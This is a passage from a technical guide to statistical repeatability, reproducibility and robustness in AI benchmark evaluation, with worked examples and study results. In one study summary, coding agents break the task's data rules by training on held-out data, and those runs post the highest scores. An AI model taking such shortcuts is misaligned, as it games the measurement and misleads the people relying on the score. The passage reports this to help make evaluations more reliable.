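Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each combination ten times at temperature zero and ten times at a setting suggested for the model, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. The standard deviation of a single run's score was as high as 1.8 points, and it was always at least as large at temperature zero as at the suggested setting.

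Temperature zero also changed what the test measured. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its suggested temperature but 20.4% at zero. An evaluator who chooses temperature zero for repeatability may get a different score without gaining any. At least one provider rejects requests at temperature zero, so some evaluators can't use it.

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested the effect of batching on their own server. They used software designed to give the same result whatever the batch size, and asked a model to rank the same sets of ten items repeatedly. When the server was otherwise idle, 98.7% of repeated rankings matched exactly, compared with 89.3% when it was also handling eight other streams of requests. The added load therefore increased disagreement on this server, but the experiment doesn't prove that load explains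 the variation at commercial providers.

### The variance of a mean score

A score depends on which tasks are in the test and on chance in each attempt. An evaluator can separate the two effects by giving each task *i* its own success rate *pᵢ*, the share of attempts that would succeed if the evaluator repeated the task indefinitely.

- The between-task variance, B, is the variance of these success rates across the family of tasks.
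- The within-task variance, W, is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), the variance of a single pass or fail on one task.

If the evaluator averages R attempts at one task, chance moves the average around *pᵢ* with variance *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)/R. The choice of task adds B. One task's average therefore has variance B + W/R, and the mean over n independently chosen tasks has a variance n times smaller:

variance of the score = B/n + W/(nR)

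The intraclass correlation is B/(B + W), the share of the variance in single attempts that comes from differences between tasks. It is 1 if the model always passes or always fails each task, and 0 if every task has the same success rate.

Suppose the five runs of the software-repair test gave these results for the 100 tasks:

| Passes out of 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
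| Number of tasks | 41 | 14 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 20 |

A task with three passes in five attempts contributes 0.6 × 0.4 × 5/4 = 0.30 to the within-task variance, W. The factor 5/4 corrects for estimating the success rate from the same five attempts. The average over all 100 tasks gives W = 0.093. The pass shares in the table have a variance of 0.163, but W/5, or 0.019, of that is due to chance, which leaves a between-task variance of B = 0.144. The intraclass correlation is B/(B + W) = 0.144/0.237, or about 0.6.

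If the tasks stay fixed, only the second term of the formula applies. The standard deviation of a single run is then √(0.093/100), or 3.0 points, close to the 2.9 calculated from the five run scores. The task-level estimate is much better, because the five scores alone only narrow the true value to between about 2 and 8 points.

### The ceiling on repetition

The number of runs appears only in the second term, so rerunning the test cannot reduce B/n. The standard errors below are in percentage points and come from the same invented data.

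| Runs per task | For these 100 tasks | For the wider family of faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.8 |

Unlimited reruns would remove all the error for these 100 tasks. But the company cares about the wider family of tasks, and there reruns can cut the standard error by at most 22%, which is 1 − √(intraclass correlation).

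Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this ceiling with 16 models and 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. Each model answered each problem five times with each of two prompts. For about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.59, where unlimited reruns would cut the standard error by 23%, to 0.95, where they would cut it by less than 3%. For the median model, the cut would be 14%.

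Those figures come from models that wrote a single answer at temperature 0.3. A repair attempt takes many steps, which gives the model more chances to diverge. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran each task five times, about 27% of tasks had mixed results with one configuration they tested and about 37% with another. Reruns therefore probably help more in tests like this one, but an evaluator has to measure the correlation for each model. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs give a usable estimate. A single run can't provide one because it doesn't show whether the model would do the same again.

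They also warn against treating every attempt as independent. The software-repair test has 500 attempts, and the usual formula for 500 independent passes and failures gives a standard error of 2.2 points. The correct figure is 4.0 for the wider family of faults and 1.4 for the fixed tasks. In the LeetCode data, the interval calculated this way was about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

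### Choosing between more runs and more tasks

The evaluator would get a more precise score from 500 different tasks attempted once each than from 100 tasks attempted five times. The standard error would be 2.2 points instead of 4.0. But each new task needs a project copy, a fault report and reliable hidden tests, and it costs far more than another attempt at an old task. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs that gives the most precision for a fixed budget:

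best number of runs = √[(W/B) × (cost of a task / cost of an attempt)]

With the invented figures, five runs are best if a new task costs about 39 times as much as an attempt. Precision changes slowly around the best value, so the exact number of runs matters little.

Running the test five times also brings the uncertainty within the company's target of ±10 points. Before the correction for scorer errors, a single run would meet the target, with a standard error of 4.9 points and an uncertainty of about ±9.8. The correction enlarges the random error and adds 1.8 points for uncertainty in the error rates, so the uncertainty becomes about ±11.8 for one run and ±9.9 for five.

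The company can also use the two variances to see what sort of failures to expect. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that two models with the same accuracy can fail very differently. If a model always fails the same tasks, its user can send those tasks to a person, but the user can't plan around failures that fall on different tasks each time. The comment therefore recommends that NIST make repeated runs a requirement instead of an optional setting.

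*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores this by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that pass. A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task that passes half the time scores 0. The software-repair test scores 0.70.

### Twenty-three runs of LiveMCPBench

Scores can vary much more when a language model also does the marking. LiveMCPBench is a 95-task test of tool use. Its usual scorer uses a language model to write fresh marking criteria for each task and then grade the attempt against them. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the whole test 23 times with the same model and settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

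The variance formula shows how unusual this is. If the 95 task results are independent within a run, W can't exceed 0.694 × 0.306 = 0.212, and it reaches that value only if every task has the same success rate. The standard deviation between runs is therefore at most √(0.212/95), or 4.7 points.

The observed standard deviation of 5.4 is above that maximum of 4.7. Something may have affected many tasks in the same run, such as a tool server that was down for an hour. Marking criteria that the scorer writes separately for each task would not explain the excess, because the 4.7 already allows for noise that is independent between tasks. The excess could also be due to chance. A standard deviation estimated from 23 runs is imprecise, and the true value could be anywhere from about 4.2 to 7.6, so these runs can't distinguish a shared cause from independent noise.

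Either way, the test repeats poorly. If the true value is 4.2 and there is no shared cause, the intraclass correlation is about 0.2, far below any value in the LeetCode data.

The reruns also combine variation in the model's behaviour with variation in the marking. Vaghasiya and colleagues say that separating the two would take repeated scoring of the same saved attempts. This takes little effort, and for test code it usually shows that the marking varies little. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran the scoring programs of Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, five times on the same saved output and got identical verdicts on all 108 tasks. Time limits can make verdicts vary, because identical code can pass or fail depending on how busy the computer is. In the LeetCode study, 7.3% of the runs failed for exceeding a time limit.

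### One task repeated 52 times

Most repeatability studies run many tasks a few times each. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, instead ran one task many times. A coding agent, which is a model in a harness, is given a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late, and edits it to improve the predictions. The score is the AUC (also called AUROC) on a million flights that the agent never sees. It is the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen late flight as more likely to be late than a randomly chosen punctual one.

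In the main experiment of the 584-run study, three agents each used two models, and each of the six pairings ran 52 times with the same data, prompt, computing budget and type of machine. Among runs that followed the task's data rules, the median pairing's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107. The six pairings' average scores differed by at most 0.0095. Retraining a finished program changed its AUC by about 0.0002, so almost all the variation between runs came from what the agents did.

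Small comparisons gave unreliable rankings. If two agents on the same model each had three runs, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. To estimate how many runs a comparison needs, the study uses a standard approximation:

runs per agent = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

The largest gap between two agents on the same model in this experiment was 0.0053, which would take about 66 runs of each agent to detect reliably. By the same formula, detecting a 3-point difference between two models on the 100 software-repair tasks takes about 16 runs of each, more than three times as many as the method uses.

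A few runs can still be useful for choosing the best result. Keeping the best of three rule-abiding attempts raised the median AUC by 0.0081. This works because the user can check each program on labelled data before choosing. A company that repairs software gets a similar benefit only if it can tell good repairs from bad ones without hidden tests.

The repeatability figure also depends on which runs the evaluator counts. Ten of the 312 runs broke the data rules, for example by training on flights reserved for checking the program, and the seven highest scores came from these ten. Counting them raises the median standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133. Evaluators should remove shortcuts before measuring repeatability, or the result will partly reflect how often the model takes them.

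The study's main limit is that it tested only one task. It gives a precise estimate of the variation within that task, but the variation on other tasks could be quite different.

### Repeating the test on different days

Runs made an hour apart share the same servers, the same load and perhaps the same fault. To measure intermediate precision, which includes the variation between days, the evaluator runs the 100 tasks twice a day on six days, each time with one attempt per task:

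| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First run (%) | 60 | 63 | 66 | 58 | 64 | 62 |
| Second run (%) | 65 | 59 | 62 | 61 | 67 | 57 |

To get the variance within a day, the evaluator squares the difference between each pair of runs, halves it and averages over the six days. This gives 8.3, or a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The six daily means have a variance of 6.0, but 4.2 of that (half of 8.3) comes from the variance within a day, because each mean averages only two runs. The remaining 1.8 is the variance between days, or a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Adding 8.3 and 1.8 and taking the square root gives an intermediate precision of 3.2 points.

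Six days are too few to be sure that the day matters, but spreading out the final test's five runs requires no extra testing. If all five take place on one day, the full 1.4 points of day-to-day variation remain in the average. If each takes place on a different day, the variation shrinks to 0.6 points. After the scorer correction, the uncertainty is about ±10.4 with all runs on one day and ±10.0 with runs on separate days, so the written procedure should specify one run a day.

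Without the paired runs, the evaluator could easily mistake ordinary noise for an overnight change. Zhu and Zhang nearly did. They had preregistered a requirement that if they sent a language model judge the same 100 requests a day later, at least 99 of its rankings had to match exactly. Only 78 did, although the requests were byte-identical and the recorded details of the replies had not changed.

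Repeating the test the next day added no measurable disagreement beyond what was already present between runs in the same afternoon, although the researchers had first called the disagreement overnight drift. They sent the same requests five times a day on two days. Median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. A second round over five days gave almost the same result. Four providers had median agreement between 74% and 88%.

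The requirement of 99 was unattainable from the start, and a pilot costing about 3 yuan would have shown this. Targets should come from what the user needs, but a laboratory would normally find out during development whether its method can come close to them. Agreement also depends on how it is measured. In the same 100 replays, the first-ranked item matched 95 times, and 98.6% of item pairs kept their order. Exact agreement on all ten items is the wrong requirement for a user who needs only the best one.

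Results sometimes differ between sessions by more than the variation within each session can explain. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, and 22 tasks (25.3%) had results in more than one band (pass, partial or fail). They repeated 50 of the 87 tasks in a separate campaign with the same configuration, and 23 (46.0%) varied.

The second campaign found more unstable tasks among 50 than the first found among all 87. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, so something probably differed between the two campaigns, but the researchers didn't identify what. From the first campaign, they calculated a between-task variance of 0.143 and a within-task variance of 0.040, which give an intraclass correlation of 0.78. An evaluator who had only that campaign's results would have been too confident in the 0.78.

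### Endpoints that change without notice

Most evaluators reach a commercial model through an endpoint, a web address where the provider runs it. The set-up behind that address can change while the model's name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints from 10 providers over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier cases. One replied that it makes changes regularly, but neither it nor another provider would give details.

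Running a full benchmark every day to catch such changes would be expensive. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes sending a fixed set of ordinary prompts and testing whether the pattern of answers has shifted. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts where two or more first tokens are almost equally probable, because a small change in the model then shows up in the answers. This costs about a thirtieth as much as the next-cheapest method that also uses only the model's output, and the paper demonstrates it on 131 endpoints. Both methods can detect a change, but the evaluator still has to rerun part of the test to see whether it affects the score.

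### A frozen model on a control chart

Laboratories check that a method stays stable after validation by measuring a control sample, taken from a large supply of stable material, with every batch of customers' samples. The chemist plots the results in order on a control chart, which has a centre line at the long-run mean, warning lines two standard deviations on either side of it, and action lines three standard deviations on either side. Only about 3 in 1,000 results from a stable method fall outside the action lines, so a single result outside them is reason to stop and investigate.

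The evaluator's equivalent of a laboratory control sample is an open-weight model that it downloads once and runs on its own computers. Suppose 20 runs on different days give a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The warning lines are then at 43.6% and 56.4%, and the action lines at 40.4% and 59.6%. The evaluator runs the control once a week, with nothing else running on the server, because load can affect results. One week the score is 38%. The evaluator finds in the logs that a package server has started to limit downloads, so some projects no longer build. It fixes this and reruns every commercial model test it has done since the last good control run.

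When a commercial model's score falls, evaluators can check whether the control model's score fell too. If it did, the likely cause is something the models share, such as the harness, the tasks or the hidden tests. Otherwise, the likely cause is the commercial model's endpoint.

*Who Drifted* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an LLM judge. The judge regularly scores a fixed set of items that people have already scored. Changes in the system under test can't affect these items, so a shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) adds a rule that after any change of provider or model version, researchers rerun a frozen set of items and continue only if chance-corrected agreement has moved by less than 0.05.

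A chart of single runs is slow to detect small changes. If a fault lowers every score by 5 points, a single control run has about a 1 in 13 chance of crossing the action line, so the fault could easily go unnoticed for three months. If the evaluator instead plots averages of five runs, and these have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, the chance rises to more than 1 in 3. But the controls then require as many attempts each week as a full test of a commercial model.

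### When the control model is withdrawn

Control samples run out, so a laboratory prepares a new supply early and measures the old and new samples together for a while. An evaluator replacing a control model can likewise run the old and new models side by side, 20 times each, to set a new mean and new control limits for the chart. The two models' means will differ, but the evaluator shouldn't shift one set of scores to match the other, because a change in the harness may affect the models differently.

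Providers retire models, so an evaluator that uses a commercial model as its control may lose it before the overlap is complete. Zhu and Zhang note that in mid-2026 one provider withdrew the general names that pointed to its latest versions. Losing the control that early ends the chart, and the evaluator can no longer tell whether a later change in its scores came from the procedure or from the models. A downloaded model is safer, although it may need old software or chips to run. Moving it to new ones can change its results, so the evaluator then needs to set new lines on the chart. Keeping two unrelated control models also protects against losing either one.

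The model under test can also become unavailable. A laboratory can store part of a customer's water sample, but the evaluator of a commercial model can keep only its logs and saved repairs. If the hidden tests are later corrected, the evaluator can run the new tests on the old repairs. Checking a later change to the harness, however, would require new attempts by a model that is no longer available.

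## Reproducibility: the same test at different organisations

One evaluator has done every run of the software-repair test so far, using the same tuned prompt, computers, account with the model's provider, and interpretation of any unclear sentence in the written procedure. A second evaluator would change all of these, so its score could differ from the first evaluator's scores by much more than those scores differ from one another.

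### Two meanings of reproducibility

Metrologists use "reproducibility" to mean agreement between different organisations' results, but in machine learning it often means that somebody can rerun the published code and get the published result. A rerun repeats any mistakes in the code, so a successful one doesn't show that an organisation working from the written procedure would get the same score.

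In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) use "reproducibility" in its machine-learning sense. They checked whether published results came with the basic settings needed to rerun the test, such as the temperature and the prompt template. In their collection of about 100,000 results for 5,816 models, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of these settings.

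Reruns can also go wrong when the settings are known. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which converts evaluation results into a common format, compared official records from the evaluation framework HELM with local reruns, question by question. On one test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched, which is consistent with random sampling. On a product-matching test, the official run and the rerun used the same recipe but selected different examples, so their scores weren't comparable. On a reasoning test, the official answers from the Pythia models were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers that scored low. Someone who saw only the official scores would have mistaken a fault in serving the models for a lack of ability.

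### How a collaborative study works

Laboratories measure reproducibility with a collaborative study. For the lead test, an organiser mixes a large tank of water, bottles it, and sends the bottles to ten laboratories. Each laboratory follows the same written method, measures several portions in one session and returns every result. The organiser then separates the scatter within laboratories from the scatter between them.

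Unlike a collaborative study, which evaluates a method, a proficiency test evaluates the laboratories, so ISO 5725-1 excludes proficiency tests and another ISO standard covers them. ISO 5725-1 also applies only to methods that give a single value on a continuous scale, although that value may be calculated from many observations. A percentage based on 100 attempts is close enough to continuous, but a single pass or fail isn't.

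The basic model in ISO 5725 splits every result into three parts:

result = general mean + laboratory effect + random error

The general mean is the average the method would give across many laboratories. The laboratory effect shifts all of one laboratory's results by the same amount while conditions stay the same, and the random error changes with every measurement. Suppose one laboratory's calibration solution is weaker than its label claims, so its lead results are all 0.3 micrograms per litre too high. The laboratory cannot detect this bias by repeating the test, but it becomes part of the scatter when many laboratories are compared, because another laboratory's solution may be too strong.

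The variance of the random error is the repeatability variance. Adding the variance of the laboratory effects gives the reproducibility variance.

Neither figure includes an error in the general mean, so a method like Method A can have excellent reproducibility and still be biased.

### Four evaluators and the software-repair test

Suppose an organiser gives four evaluators the written procedure, harness 1.0 and all 400 tasks, and asks them to test the same version of one model. Each evaluator tunes its own prompt on the 296 tuning tasks, because tuning is part of the method, and then runs the 100 final tasks five times. The study therefore captures the variation due to tuning, which one evaluator's run-to-run figure leaves out. Each evaluator makes about 6,400 attempts, 92% of them for tuning. Nobody sees anyone else's scores until all four have submitted theirs.

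The four evaluators' averages are 60%, 66%, 58% and 64%, with an overall mean of 62%. Each evaluator's runs have a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of the four averages | (2² + 4² + 4² + 2²) / 3 | 13.3 |
| Part due to run-to-run chance | 3² / 5 | 1.8 |
| Between-evaluator variance | 13.3 − 1.8 | 11.5 |
| Reproducibility variance | 11.5 + 3² | 20.5 |
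| Reproducibility standard deviation | √20.5 | 4.5 points |
| Reproducibility limit | 2.8 × 4.53 | 12.7 points |

The subtraction removes run-to-run chance, as it did for the daily means. If the evaluators had no effects of their own, their averages would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The observed standard deviation is 3.7 points, and chance alone would produce one that large less than 1% of the time.

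Two single runs by different evaluators should differ by no more than the reproducibility limit 95% of the time. The factor 2.8 is √2 × 1.96, because the standard deviation of the difference between two results is √2 times that of one result, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. If the company gets 57% from one evaluator and 68% from another, the 11-point gap isn't evidence that either made a mistake. An 11-point gap between two runs by the same evaluator would be evidence of a mistake, because it exceeds the repeatability limit of 8.4 points.

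More runs help only a little, because repetition doesn't reduce the evaluator effect. The limit for comparing two five-run averages is 10.2 points, and it would still be 9.5 with unlimited runs.

The evaluator effect has a standard deviation of 3.4 points and applies to any score the company buys. The scorer correction divides every score by 0.87, which raises this standard deviation to 3.9 points, or an uncertainty of about ±7.8. The choice of tasks, the runs and the scorer's error rates contribute another ±10, so the combined uncertainty is √(10² + 7.8²), or about ±13, which is more than the company accepts. Averaging the scores of all four evaluators would reduce it to about ±10.4 but cost four times as much.

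### How uncertain the estimate is

With only four evaluators, the estimate of how much evaluators differ is very rough. If their effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the reproducibility standard deviation runs from about 3.4 to 14 points, which puts the reproducibility limit between about 10 and 39 points. Differences between evaluators would hardly matter at the low end of that range, but at the high end a score from one evaluator would be nearly useless for the company's decision.

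The interval is wide because there are too few evaluators, so increasing the runs per evaluator from five to fifty would barely change it. With 32 evaluators, the number of laboratories in the European fibre project, and the same scatter, it would run from 4.0 to 5.5 points. Few AI tests could attract that many participants. The evaluator should therefore report the 4.5 points with the interval and the number of participants, and shouldn't treat 12.7 points as an established limit.

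Differences between organisations can also depend on the model under test. If an evaluator's servers cut off long outputs, only the models that write at length will score lower. To show this, the study would have to cover all three models in the validation plan, tripling its cost.

### The 2024 pilot on Llama 3.1

The closest thing to a collaborative study of a capability test is now two years old. In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B using two evaluation frameworks, Inspect and Moonshot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, published the scores.

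The institutes compared results on two public benchmarks, GSM8K and SQuAD2.0. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths word problems, while SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions with no answer. The F1 score used for SQuAD2.0 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and measures how closely the model's wording matches the reference answer. Only the US ran the third benchmark, a multilingual test called MMMLU, so the institutes could not compare results on it.

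| Institute | GSM8K, first result (%) | GSM8K, after debugging (%) | SQuAD2.0, F1 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the US used the same examples. Their first results still differed by up to 6.5 points. After sharing code and logs, they traced the gap to output parsing (how the software extracts the final answer from the model's text) and the limit on reasoning length, and only Singapore's score changed.

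The standard deviation of the three scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9 after the institutes read one another's logs and fixed the code together. A company that hires a single evaluator gets a result more like one of the first three, so 3.4 is the more relevant figure, although three institutes are too few to estimate the spread well. The network also thought that GSM8K was probably saturated, and scores near 100% have little room to differ.

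On SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts to explore the effect. The US institute had the model reason step by step, wrote prescriptive instructions and spent extra time optimising them. The UK and Singapore institutes used basic instructions without step-by-step reasoning, and Singapore added four worked examples. The standard deviation across the three was 4.7 points, more than ten times the ±0.3 and ±0.4 that the US and UK gave for their own results. Those uncertainties therefore don't show how much another organisation's result might differ. The software-repair procedure is meant to limit such differences by giving every evaluator up to 20 prompts and the same tuning tasks, but it can't make evaluators equally good at writing prompts.

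### Later joint exercises

The second joint exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested agents. When its results came out in July 2025, the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reported that the office had run the cybersecurity strand with two other members, the UK and Australia.

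*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three members tested two open models on 40 Cybench tasks and 79 tasks from InterCode, a second set of security puzzles. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the same basic tools. Each member then varied different settings, such as the temperature or the prompt.

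The exercise was about which settings matter, and its analysis doesn't measure reproducibility. The main statistical model has terms for the model under test, the task, the token limit, the tools, the prompt and the temperature, but none for the organisation that ran the test. Because different members varied different settings, a quirk in one member's set-up could be mistaken for the effect of a setting. Publishing each member's baseline scores separately would have given an estimate of the between-evaluator variance without any new runs, although with three organisations it would have been even less certain than the estimate from four in the invented study.

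A written procedure should specify any limits on which tokens a model can choose, as well as the temperature. In the strand, both models ran at the same baseline temperature, but one could choose only from the 64 most probable tokens, and only from those within the top 95% of the total probability, while the other had neither limit. If a procedure fixes only the temperature, such limits depend on the defaults in each evaluator's software, so two evaluators could follow it and still use different settings.

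In the common-risks strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the main tests while other members translated tasks and marked the answers in their own languages. This divided the work efficiently, but it gives even less information about how closely two organisations' results would agree.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the network's meeting in Seoul, does not mention a fourth exercise. The members plan more best-practice guidance, particularly on agents.

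### Published scores for the same model

Without joint studies, the main evidence comes from organisations that happened to publish scores for the same model on the same test. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes a recipe for the later stages of training a language model, lists cases its developers found while gathering scores for comparison.

| Model and test | Organisation reporting | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
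| Qwen3.5-122B on AIME 25 | Red Hat AI | 92.92 |
| | NVIDIA | 90.36 |
| | Li Auto | 89.48 |
| GPT-OSS-120B on Multi-challenge | NVIDIA | 58.29 |
| | The benchmark's owner | 45.34 |

AIME 25 has only 30 competition maths problems, so the 3.4-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is about one problem. The 13-point gap on Multi-challenge is big enough to change almost any ranking. *Rufus-Air* doesn't identify the cause of either gap, but it warns that published scores come from different configurations. NVIDIA reported win rates on a chat benchmark without naming the judge or the baseline model, so nobody could compare them directly with other results.

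None of these organisations developed the model they tested, so the table shows disagreement between outside parties. Reuel and colleagues looked at reports from all parties, including developers. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. These cases aren't a random sample, since organisations tend to rerun popular benchmarks, but they show that disagreement is common where scores can be compared.

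Readers usually can't explain a gap between a developer's score and an outside party's. In Reuel and colleagues' paired reports, outside parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings for rerunning a test, and developers supplied 0.0%. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, and only 8 of them included any third-party evaluation.

The ISO model also fits developers poorly. It treats laboratory effects as random draws, equally likely to raise or lower a result. A developer has a commercial interest in a high score, knows its own model best, and can choose which harness to report. An evaluator should check whether developers' scores consistently differ from its own in one direction, instead of adding the developer to the study as a fifth laboratory. Suppose an evaluator tests ten models, and the developers' scores are higher than its own on nine of them.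 If neither side tended to score higher, the developers would have the higher score on at least nine models only about 1% of the time. The pattern wouldn't show whose scores were right, since the developers may have elicited more of each model's ability.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. Of the 40 reports, 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores from elsewhere, and 8 reran the other models under one set-up. If a report compares its own 69% on the software-repair test with a rival's copied 62%, the 7-point gap should be judged against the reproducibility limit, and it is well within that limit. If one evaluator tests both models, any effect that shifts both scores equally cancels out. However, a developer that reruns a rival's model may put less effort into tuning it than its own.

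### Debugging towards the expected answer

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check early that their results are broadly consistent with developer-reported scores or other published evaluations, and to investigate large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to catch a badly served model. The network suggests using the exploratory tasks, but the software-repair test has only four, so each is worth 25 percentage points and only a very large fault would show. The 296 tuning tasks would give a far better check.

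Following the advice also makes results look more reproducible than they are. An evaluator that looks for bugs only when its score is lower than the developer's will fix the faults that lower its score and leave in the ones that raise it. Its final score will drift towards the developer's, and readers will mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. The 2024 pilot had a milder version of this problem, because the institutes knew one another's scores while debugging. An evaluator can reduce the risk by recording its first score before looking at anyone else's, reporting it alongside the final one, and searching just as hard for faults when its score is higher than expected.

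### When agreement comes from a shared error

ISO assumes that every laboratory measures an identical item in the same way. Laboratories in a collaborative study still usually bring their own instruments, staff and chemicals, so their errors are largely independent. AI evaluators, however, may share almost everything. In the cybersecurity strand, the members used Cybench code from the US institute and adopted common conventions from Inspect. The network recommends shared frameworks because they reduce coding mistakes and help others replicate a result, and the pilot's parsing problem illustrates the need for them. But a fault in shared code affects every evaluator's score in the same way, so it shifts the general mean and comparing evaluators can't reveal it.

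The software-repair study has such an error. All four evaluators used the same overly strict test code, so their average of 62% is about 6 points too low, and adding evaluators wouldn't change that.

Real task sets have similar faults. Seah and colleagues found an InterCode task whose instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In another task, both models failed all ten attempts, at least partly because the test environment couldn't reach an online file that opened normally in a web browser. Any organisation that copied the tasks and the environment would probably get the same failures, and the matching scores would look like good reproducibility.

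Sharing a model endpoint can also make a method look more reproducible than it is. Suppose that, in the four-evaluator study, the two evaluators that scored 60% and 58% used a cloud company's copy of the model, and the two that scored 66% and 64% used the developer's own endpoint. The scores within each pair differ by 2 points, about what run-to-run chance would produce, while the pairs' averages differ by 6. Most of the variation then comes from the endpoints, and the study has two independent results instead of four. Had all four used the cloud copy, they would all have scored about 59%, and the organiser would have concluded that the method reproduces very well.

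The organiser can design the study to expose some of this. It can record which framework, task files and endpoint each evaluator used, and recruit evaluators who differ in these. It can also ask one evaluator to write new test code from the written rules for a correct repair, and to run it on everyone's saved repairs, which requires no new attempts by the model. Any repair that the old and new test code mark differently is worth reading by hand. Testing an open-weight model removes the shared endpoint but adds new differences, because each evaluator has to serve its own copy of the model and may do it badly.

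Unequal access is harder to design around. One evaluator may have the model with its safeguards switched off while another has the public version, which refuses to work on password code. They are then testing different samples, so the gap between their scores isn't a measure of the method's reproducibility. The cybersecurity strand avoided this problem by testing open models. For closed models, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Measuring reproducibility requires at least two organisations to have the same access.

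A collaborative study also requires every participant to have the tasks, and each extra copy makes them more likely to leak into training data. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian institute argues for maximum transparency but still allows evaluators to withhold sensitive material, such as cyber datasets, to prevent misuse and contamination. Evaluators could take turns running a test that uses such material at one secure site, but they would then share the site's computers and software.

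## Robustness: changing the procedure on purpose

A collaborative study measures how much evaluators' scores differ, but it doesn't identify which part of the procedure causes the differences. To find out, a laboratory runs a ruggedness test, in which it deliberately changes parts of its own method and checks whether the result changes. ASTM, a standards organisation, recommends running this test in one laboratory, on uniform material, before any study between laboratories, so that the laboratory can correct weaknesses in the method first.

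### Seven changes in eight runs

For the lead test, the chemist lists conditions that might matter, such as the amount of acid, the heating time and the brand of acid, and picks a slightly different setting for each. The University of Tartu's *Validation of liquid chromatography mass spectrometry (LC-MS) methods* bases the size of each change on the errors in ordinary laboratory work. If technicians measure the acid to within 2%, for example, the chemist might change the amount by 3%.

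OIV wants the written method to state the permitted limits for each condition. Deviations within those limits, alone or in combination, shouldn't push the method outside its agreed uncertainty. Since most conditions have a negligible effect, the chemist can usually change several at once. The statistician W. J. Youden described a plan that tests seven conditions in eight runs.

The software-repair test has no LLM judge, so the seven conditions below include the computer that runs the hidden tests instead of a judge. Each change could happen unintentionally when another evaluator takes over the procedure.

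| | Part of the procedure | Normal setting | Changed setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Prompt wording | The tuned prompt | The same instructions in other words |
| B | Tool set | Commands and a file-search tool | Commands only |
| C | Context handling | The model sees the whole record of its attempt | The harness cuts old command output |
| D | Budget | 100 steps | 80 steps |
| E | Time limit for the hidden tests | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
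| F | Computer that runs the hidden tests | Idle | Busy with other work |
| G | Model provider | The developer's endpoint | A cloud company's copy |

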